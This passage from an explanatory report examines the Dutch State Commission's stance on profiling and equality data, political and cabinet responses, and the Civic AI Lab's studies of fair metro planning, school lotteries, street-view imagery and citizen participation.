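The State Commission supports equality data, provided people explicitly agree to the use of their data and participate fully in making the resulting policy. It cites European guidelines under which people take part voluntarily and state their own ethnicity or sexual orientation.

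Consent protects people, but it can also distort the results. In another invented example, 200 of the 1,000 children in a district have obesity. If only 40% of their families agree to share data, compared with 80% of the other families, the researchers get data on 80 children with obesity and 640 without. They would report a rate of 11%, when the true rate is 20%. Families who fear judgement or distrust the city may be the most likely to refuse, so a voluntary survey can hide the inequality it is meant to measure. Researchers can correct for this only if they know something about the people who refused.

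The commissioners are much more doubtful about supportive profiling. They accept that a profile could help people in theory, but don't think the government should use one now. Agencies have too little control over what happens to their data, and can't always tell beforehand whether something will help people or punish them. A debt counsellor's list of families in financial trouble, for example, would also interest a fraud investigator. The same people, who depend on the state for their income, would come under scrutiny again. The commissioners think more direct and less intrusive support is possible.

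That is often true, since an office that knows a family is entitled to an allowance could simply pay it. But the case against supportive profiling is weaker than the case against profiling for checks, because selecting people at random would miss most of those who need help. Offering help to everyone works if there is enough of it. Otherwise someone has to choose who gets it, and a first-come, first-served rule tends to favour people who already know how to deal with officials.

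### Obesity and crime in the lab's own work

These doubts matter for the Civic AI Lab too. According to ICAI, the lab's obesity project is meant to "predict trends and target interventions". This could mean predicting which neighbourhoods will have more children with obesity, then building playgrounds or improving school meals there. Such work is similar to mapping, and a wrong prediction would mostly waste money.

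If the city instead used a model to pick out individual children, that would be supportive profiling. A child could get help from a dietitian earlier, but a school or youth worker might read a high score as a sign of neglect and ask questions about the parents. The same score could lead to help or suspicion depending on who receives it, which is the State Commission's point. The city could reduce the danger by keeping predictions at neighbourhood level, or by offering the help to every family and never passing on individual scores.

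The lab's inequality maps raise a different problem because they include crime. Recorded crime, unlike income, depends partly on where the police patrol. In the example with equal error rates, a map of detected errors would make A look three times as bad as B. A crime map based on police records can be wrong in the same way, and the police could then use it to decide where to patrol. Surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime would be a safer source.

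An agency can use even an accurate map to profile a family by looking up its postcode, which the commissioners call a well-known proxy for race because Dutch neighbourhoods are segregated. A civic version of the maps therefore needs rules about who may use them and for what, as well as good data.

### How agencies, parties and the cabinet responded

The State Commission repeated its call to stop in its final report of 8 June 2026. DUO had particular reason to listen, because its fraud checks had mainly targeted students with a migration background, and the government had apologised, repaid fines and paid compensation. But Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026) reported that DUO was already working on a new system to find students who misuse the grant. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, promised an independent check before the system starts, which meets part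 of the State Commission's fallback conditions but not its call to stop.

In the letter *Commissiedebat 21 mei 2026 inzake Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026), the privacy foundation Privacy First and a Dutch committee of human rights lawyers asked members of parliament to extend the halt to companies that fight crime on the government's behalf. They mainly meant banks, which have to look for money laundering and use profiles to do it. They argue that this causes exactly the same problems, and cite a public admission by ING in May 2025. The proposal is consistent, since a customer whose account is frozen is no better off because a company made the decision. But it would be harder to carry out, because European law requires banks to look for money laundering.

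Most of the working group behind the draft standard for profiling algorithms thought that a profile with an indirect racial effect could in theory be justified. The human rights groups Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete replied that no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling, and that the standard should not allow for one.

Some of the reaction in parliament concerned other recommendations. In the lower house's debate on 10 June, the party DENK proposed making local anti-discrimination policy compulsory (Tweede Kamer, *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, 2026). The same day, in *Vragen van het lid Schilder* (2026), Schilder of the Markuszower group objected to the final report's call for politicians and media to be less reticent about remarks that the commissioners consider racist, and noted that a former Labour senator had led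 the commissioners.

The cabinet has been more willing to take up another of the State Commission's ideas, a "discrimination test" that public bodies use to look for risks of discrimination in their own work. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, urged them to sign up for the voluntary test on the day of the final report, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026). Mirko Noordegraaf, the State Commission's former vice-chair, said at a meeting with senators on 29 September that organisations do change their policies after taking the test, but that it should be somewhat more binding, according to Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026).

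The cabinet postponed its answer on profiling. On 10 July, in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, Heerma (2026) thanked the commissioners for their "valuable" reports and said the cabinet would address profiling in its response to the final report. The cabinet had apparently not yet responded by 14 October, when *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) included an item on planning the response.

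## Developing AI with citizens: projects, results and reception

While the cabinet works on its answer about profiling, the Civic AI Lab has been trying to build an alternative. Its published studies have done more to tackle inequality than to involve citizens.

### For people, with people, by people

In the 2023 lecture, Ghebreab said that AI for people was still the dominant approach, including in his own group. He wanted to move on to AI with people and even by people, which he thought should be "the next frontier of AI". Verhagen presented these as three steps in his talk of January 2025. AI for people is top-down, AI with people means co-creation, and AI by people raises the question of who owns the technology. On ownership, Verhagen only ruled out Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

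Neither of them spelled out who would hold which powers. The table gives one way to tell the steps apart.

| Step | Who chooses the problem | Who supplies the data | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for people | Officials and researchers | Public bodies and companies, from records about residents | Officials and funders |
| AI with people | Residents, officials and researchers together | Public bodies, and residents who choose to contribute | Any of the partners, if residents are full partners |
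| AI by people | Residents, with experts working for them | Residents, or public bodies on residents' terms | Residents |

The last column matters most, since residents who can't refuse a system depend on officials' goodwill. Supplying data gives people the least power, since anyone who uses a phone or files a tax return already does it.

### A fair metro line

In *Smart Transportation Without Neurons* (2026), Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos used reinforcement learning to plan a new metro line in Amsterdam and another in Xi'an, China. They divided each city into a grid. The program picks a starting cell, then repeatedly moves to one of the eight neighbouring cells, placing a station each time, until it runs out of money, stations or permitted moves. It earns a reward for the travel demand the line serves. After 25,000 attempts, it has a table of scores for every move from every cell, and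 planners can read and change this table.

The researchers sorted the cells into five groups by average house price, as a stand-in for wealth. When they rewarded the program for the total demand its lines served, the most expensive areas gained more than the cheapest in both cities. The difference was larger in Amsterdam, where expensive homes dominate the centre. Rewards for sharing the gains evenly narrowed the gap, but the lines served less demand overall. When the reward counted only the poorest group, the resulting line in Xi'an helped other groups too. In Amsterdam, where the poorest group is concentrated in the southeast, it helped mainly that group.

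An invented example shows why the choice of reward matters. Group A is richer than group B, and the numbers are the extra journeys each plan makes possible.

| Plan | A gains | B gains | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Two | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Three | 5 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

Plan two is more equal than plan one and has the same total. It is also better than plan three, because A gains more and B loses nothing. If the ground is too soft for plan two, plan three gives B three times as much as plan one, but provides one fewer journey in total and five fewer for A.

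A formula can express this choice but can't settle it, because setting the weights is a political decision. If the smaller gain in each plan gets weight *w* and the larger gets 1 − *w*, plan one scores 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*, and plan three scores 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*. Plan three scores higher when *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The metro study uses weighted sums for its equal-sharing rewards, and the researchers set the weights.

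The other rewards involve political choices too. A reward that counts only B's gains scores plans two and three equally, although plan two gives A an extra journey without reducing B's gains. Equal gains also leave existing inequality unchanged. If A could already make 20 journeys and B only 4, the gap under plan two would still be 16.

The simple method needed 18 times fewer attempts than deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Its estimated training emissions were also 12 times lower on average, although deep reinforcement learning emitted only a little over a kilogram of CO2 per model. Michailidis and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. But in Amsterdam, the simple method served about 16% less demand when the goal was to maximize total demand served, and an older technique, a genetic algorithm, had the best average scores on both equal-sharing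 rewards.

The Xi'an data came from a month of GPS records from 25 million phones. The researchers had no such records for Amsterdam, so they estimated travel from distance and how often people visit places. Both approaches can miss trips people would make if they had a way to make them, which is a serious gap in a study of unequal access.

This is AI for people, and the paper does not describe residents helping to choose the weights or report that the city changed any metro line because of the research. The researchers warn that automated planning can reduce public engagement.

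### Better transport, more mixed schools?

The earlier study *Tackling school segregation with transportation network interventions*, later summarised by Michailidis, Tasnim and colleagues (2025), simulated how adding transport links affects school segregation. In the simulation, families weigh travel time against the share of pupils from their own group, and a lottery then assigns the places. The researchers measured segregation on a scale from 0, where every school has the same mix, to 1, where the groups share no schools.

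The new links reduced segregation by up to 35% under certain conditions. In the simulation of Amsterdam, they worked best when families cared moderately about who else attended a school. When families cared only about distance, segregation was already low, at 0.25 in schools compared with 0.40 in neighbourhoods. When they cared mostly about having similar classmates, better transport had limited effect. A city can use the simulation to see when a new bus line might help, but someone still has to find out how much real parents care about distance and classmates.

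### Asking parents about the school lottery

Amsterdam adopted a lottery for secondary schools in 2016. The method, Random Serial Dictatorship, puts pupils in random order and gives each in turn the highest-ranked school on their list that still has a place. Nobody can gain by listing schools dishonestly, but some pupils get a school far down their list. *One-sided matching under strategic reporting* (2026), Mayesha Tasnim's doctoral thesis, examines whether the city could do better.

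One alternative, rank minimisation, assigns pupils to schools so that their places are, on average, as high on their lists as possible. Tasnim, Weesie and colleagues report in *Strategic Manipulation of Preferences in the Rank Minimization Mechanism* that it can produce significantly better matches than a random order. But it can also reward dishonest lists. Suppose that two pupils want the last place at school A, and both like B second. The first pupil honestly lists A and then B, while the second lists A, then X, a popular school that is already full, and then B. If the first pupil gets A, the second gets a third choice, and their ranks add up to 4. If the second gets A, the first gets B, and the ranks add up to 3, so the algorithm gives A to the dishonest pupil.

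A placement guarantee added to the Amsterdam rules in 2019 also gave families a reason to list schools strategically. The city did not publicise this widely, and parents heard about it informally from one another. To discourage strategic lists, the school boards then stopped publishing figures that had helped families estimate their chances.

In *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice* (2025), Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues tested whether this secrecy was necessary. They asked 140 parents who were about to enter the real lottery to imagine that they preferred schools A, B and C, in that order. The parents could submit that list, a mildly strategic one that replaced C with a popular school, or an aggressive one that put two popular schools after A. They chose three times, with different information each time.

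| What parents saw | Honest list | Mild strategy | Aggressive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No odds | 80.1% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Realistic odds, with high risk | 57.4% | 38.3% | 4.3% |
| Odds raised to 90% for the aggressive list | 40.4% | 20.6% | 39.0% |

According to the University of Amsterdam's *How can algorithms allocate school places fairly* (2026), explaining the risks can discourage people from listing schools strategically. The figures hardly support this, since the share of strategic lists rose from about 20% to 43% when parents saw realistic odds. Only aggressive lists became rarer, and the drop was about two parents. The parents also went through the rounds in the same order, so some may have changed their answer because the researchers kept asking.

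A better argument for openness is that strategic lists helped only 1–2% of Amsterdam pupils in earlier simulations, so parents would rarely see odds as tempting as 90%. Secrecy also favours families who hear about the tricks from friends. But publishing figures isn't enough. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026) note in *Rules, Choice, and Chance* that New York released lottery numbers in 2021 with little explanation, which probably helped privileged families most.

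The survey falls between AI for people and AI with people. The researchers worked with local education policymakers, and the Onderwijs Consumenten Organisatie (OCO), a non-profit that supports parents, helped shape the study and find participants. But the parents could only choose between lists that the researchers had written. Verhagen described more open conversations, in which the lab asks parents in Amsterdam's Southeast district whether the school algorithm feels humane.

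In September 2026 the University of Amsterdam still described the lottery as the city's current system. It said that Tasnim's work doesn't point to one simple replacement and that policymakers should test proposed rules more broadly before introducing them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, working independently, show why with a small example. Four pupils apply to four schools, and a new rule makes everyone list at least three schools instead of one. The share without a place falls from 25% to zero, but the share who get their first choice also falls, from 75% to 50%. Publishing only one of these figures would hide part of the effect. The pupil who gains a place is in a different district from the pupil who loses a first choice.

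### What street pictures can tell a city

The lab also studied whether computers can judge neighbourhoods from photographs. In *Perceptive Visual Urban Analytics is Not (Yet) Suitable for Municipalities*, Alpherts, Ghebreab and colleagues (2024) linked 323,124 panoramas of Amsterdam to house prices. They compared three methods that show which parts of a picture go with high or low prices. Of the two methods that can also predict prices, one put 32% of the images in the correct price band out of twelve, and the other 16%.

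The researchers then showed the explanations to 51 experts, including 19 employees of the cities of Amsterdam and Rotterdam. The experts' average trust in the three methods ranged from 4.2 to 5.7 out of 10. One method sometimes highlighted parts of the car that carried the camera. The most trusted method often picked out the look of a particular neighbourhood instead of anything connected with price. The researchers concluded that cities should not use these methods yet.

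This result is useful because it may keep a city from basing policy on bad evidence. But the survey included only municipal staff and researchers, although the project aimed to help cities make neighbourhoods more liveable. *Wildly Efficient*, a study of how people perceive streets, notes that global models miss nuances in residents' perceptions.

Amsterdam wants its panorama cars to cover the whole city every year without favouring any neighbourhood. In *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data*, Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord (2025) found that the centre had too many pictures and the north and east too few. Their interviews with six people involved in the process suggested that this happens because drivers who meet traffic or roadworks in the centre come back another day, and the software removes near-identical pictures only if they date from the same day. A model trained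 on all the pictures would therefore learn more about the centre. The city could correct much of the imbalance by also removing duplicates from different days.

Both studies are AI for people, and neither reports a change in city policy.

### Projects with communities

Other projects come closer to Ghebreab's second step. In the lecture, he described Heritage4Future, in which his group works with Afro-Caribbean communities in the Netherlands to add untold stories to archives. This gives AI developers more representative data and teaches policymakers about experiences that their records leave out. Ghebreab did not say whether the communities can later withdraw their stories or decide which models may use them.

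He also described CommuniCity, an EU project that uses co-creation to bring technology companies and government services closer to the needs of marginalised groups. He wanted it to transform people's experiences of technology "critically, not superficially". The work had just started, so he had no results to report.

The largest test is URRRRRban (Urban Resilience through Responsive, Relational, Representative and Responsible Policymaking), a Twente-led project that the lab has joined. Mascha van der Voort leads the project, and the Dutch research council, NWO, awarded it €3.1 million as a whole in 2025. According to the University of Amsterdam, Ghebreab, his colleague Aida Kalender and the lab will lead the work on AI, together with communities that have little trust in government.

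These communities may have good reasons for their distrust. If a city asks them to help improve a system but runs it regardless of what they say, it will confirm that distrust. The project would build more trust if officials agreed before the work began that participants could reject a system altogether.

### How partners have received the lab

The City of Amsterdam helped fund the lab's metro study and school survey. Deputy mayor Touria Meliani opened the lab with leaders of the two universities, according to openresearch.amsterdam. In 2024 the lab's researchers met aldermen Alexander Scholtes of Amsterdam and Faouzi Achbar of Rotterdam, and an official from Curaçao's regulatory authority, to share lessons and discuss a second phase, Civic AI Lab 2.0.

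The University of Amsterdam says that the lab has had "a significant scientific and societal impact". The university runs the lab and has an interest in its success, and it gave no example of a policy that the lab had changed. The claim of scientific impact has some outside support, because conferences accepted the studies of schools and street pictures. Other researchers also use the work. For example, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), on a "right to AI" in public space, cites the study of Amsterdam's panoramas. NWO's grant is also an outside judgement, but of a plan. To evaluate the societal impact, someone would have to find out whether residents can now reach more places or get into better schools because of the lab's work.

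### Does participation give people power?

A common worry about participation is that it becomes a token gesture. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* also cites, places consultation below partnership and citizen control, because people who are consulted have no guarantee that anyone will act on their opinions. The school survey and the talks with parents in Southeast are consultation. They can still be worthwhile, since a parent who tells researchers that the algorithm feels inhumane may point out a fault that no simulation would find. But the lab should not count them as AI by people, or even as full co-creation, until parents can change the rules.

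It also matters which parents take part. Just over half of those surveyed had a master's degree or doctorate, and at least 35% had a household income of €100,000 or more. This partly suited the researchers, who mainly wanted to study families likely to act strategically, but they acknowledge that the sample included few parents with low incomes or little education. A city that based its rules on these answers would be listening mostly to people who already do well. Paying participants, offering interpreters and going to places where people already meet would help, though the most distrustful residents might still stay away.

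Even with a perfectly representative group, AI by people could work against the equal opportunity that civic AI is meant to bring about if it means giving people what they list. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use the example of school assignment to argue that satisfying individual preferences can hold back social justice when resources are limited. In the lab's own simulation, for example, schools can become more segregated when families prefer classmates like their own children.

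Robertson and Salehi still want participation, but in forms that let people express more than a ranking. For instance, parents could discuss whether the city should reserve places for poorer pupils or open another good school, which the city can't learn from their rankings of existing schools. This fits Ghebreab's hope that people will change their values by working with others. But parents could also discuss the matter thoroughly and decide to keep their schools as they are. Ghebreab would then have to choose between citizens' control and equal opportunity, and he has not said which should come first.

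Elected politicians might also object that Amsterdam's voters already choose a city council, so a smaller group of volunteers shouldn't be able to stop a project. The council has a strong claim to the final say over a system that covers the whole city, such as the school lottery. Its claim is weaker when a system singles out a minority that the majority can outvote, as fraud checks often do. The people under scrutiny then have a better case for a veto, or at least for a right to make the council vote again.

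Finally, the city funds the lab, supplies data and helped choose its first projects, and these ties can influence research even when no one suppresses a result. When Alpherts and colleagues tried to find out why the street pictures were uneven, the city and its contractors asked them not to interview drivers in sheltered employment. The request may well have protected vulnerable workers, but it also meant that the research left out the people who knew most about the routes.

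Still, the lab has shown some independence. It worked with the city's own pictures and staff but concluded that cities should not adopt a new technology, and it questioned the school boards' decision to publish less. A harder test would be to study a system the city already uses and wants to keep, such as one that selects residents for checks. The lab could prepare by securing the right to publish before it receives the data.

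Outside researchers can also do some of this work without privileged access. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues built an open-source tool that creates realistic school preferences from published totals and tests new rules on them. When they repeated a comparison for Chile using artificial preferences instead of real ones, they reached the same broad conclusions. A parents' group in Amsterdam could commission a similar test without asking the city for any child's records, but the school boards would need to resume publishing enough figures.
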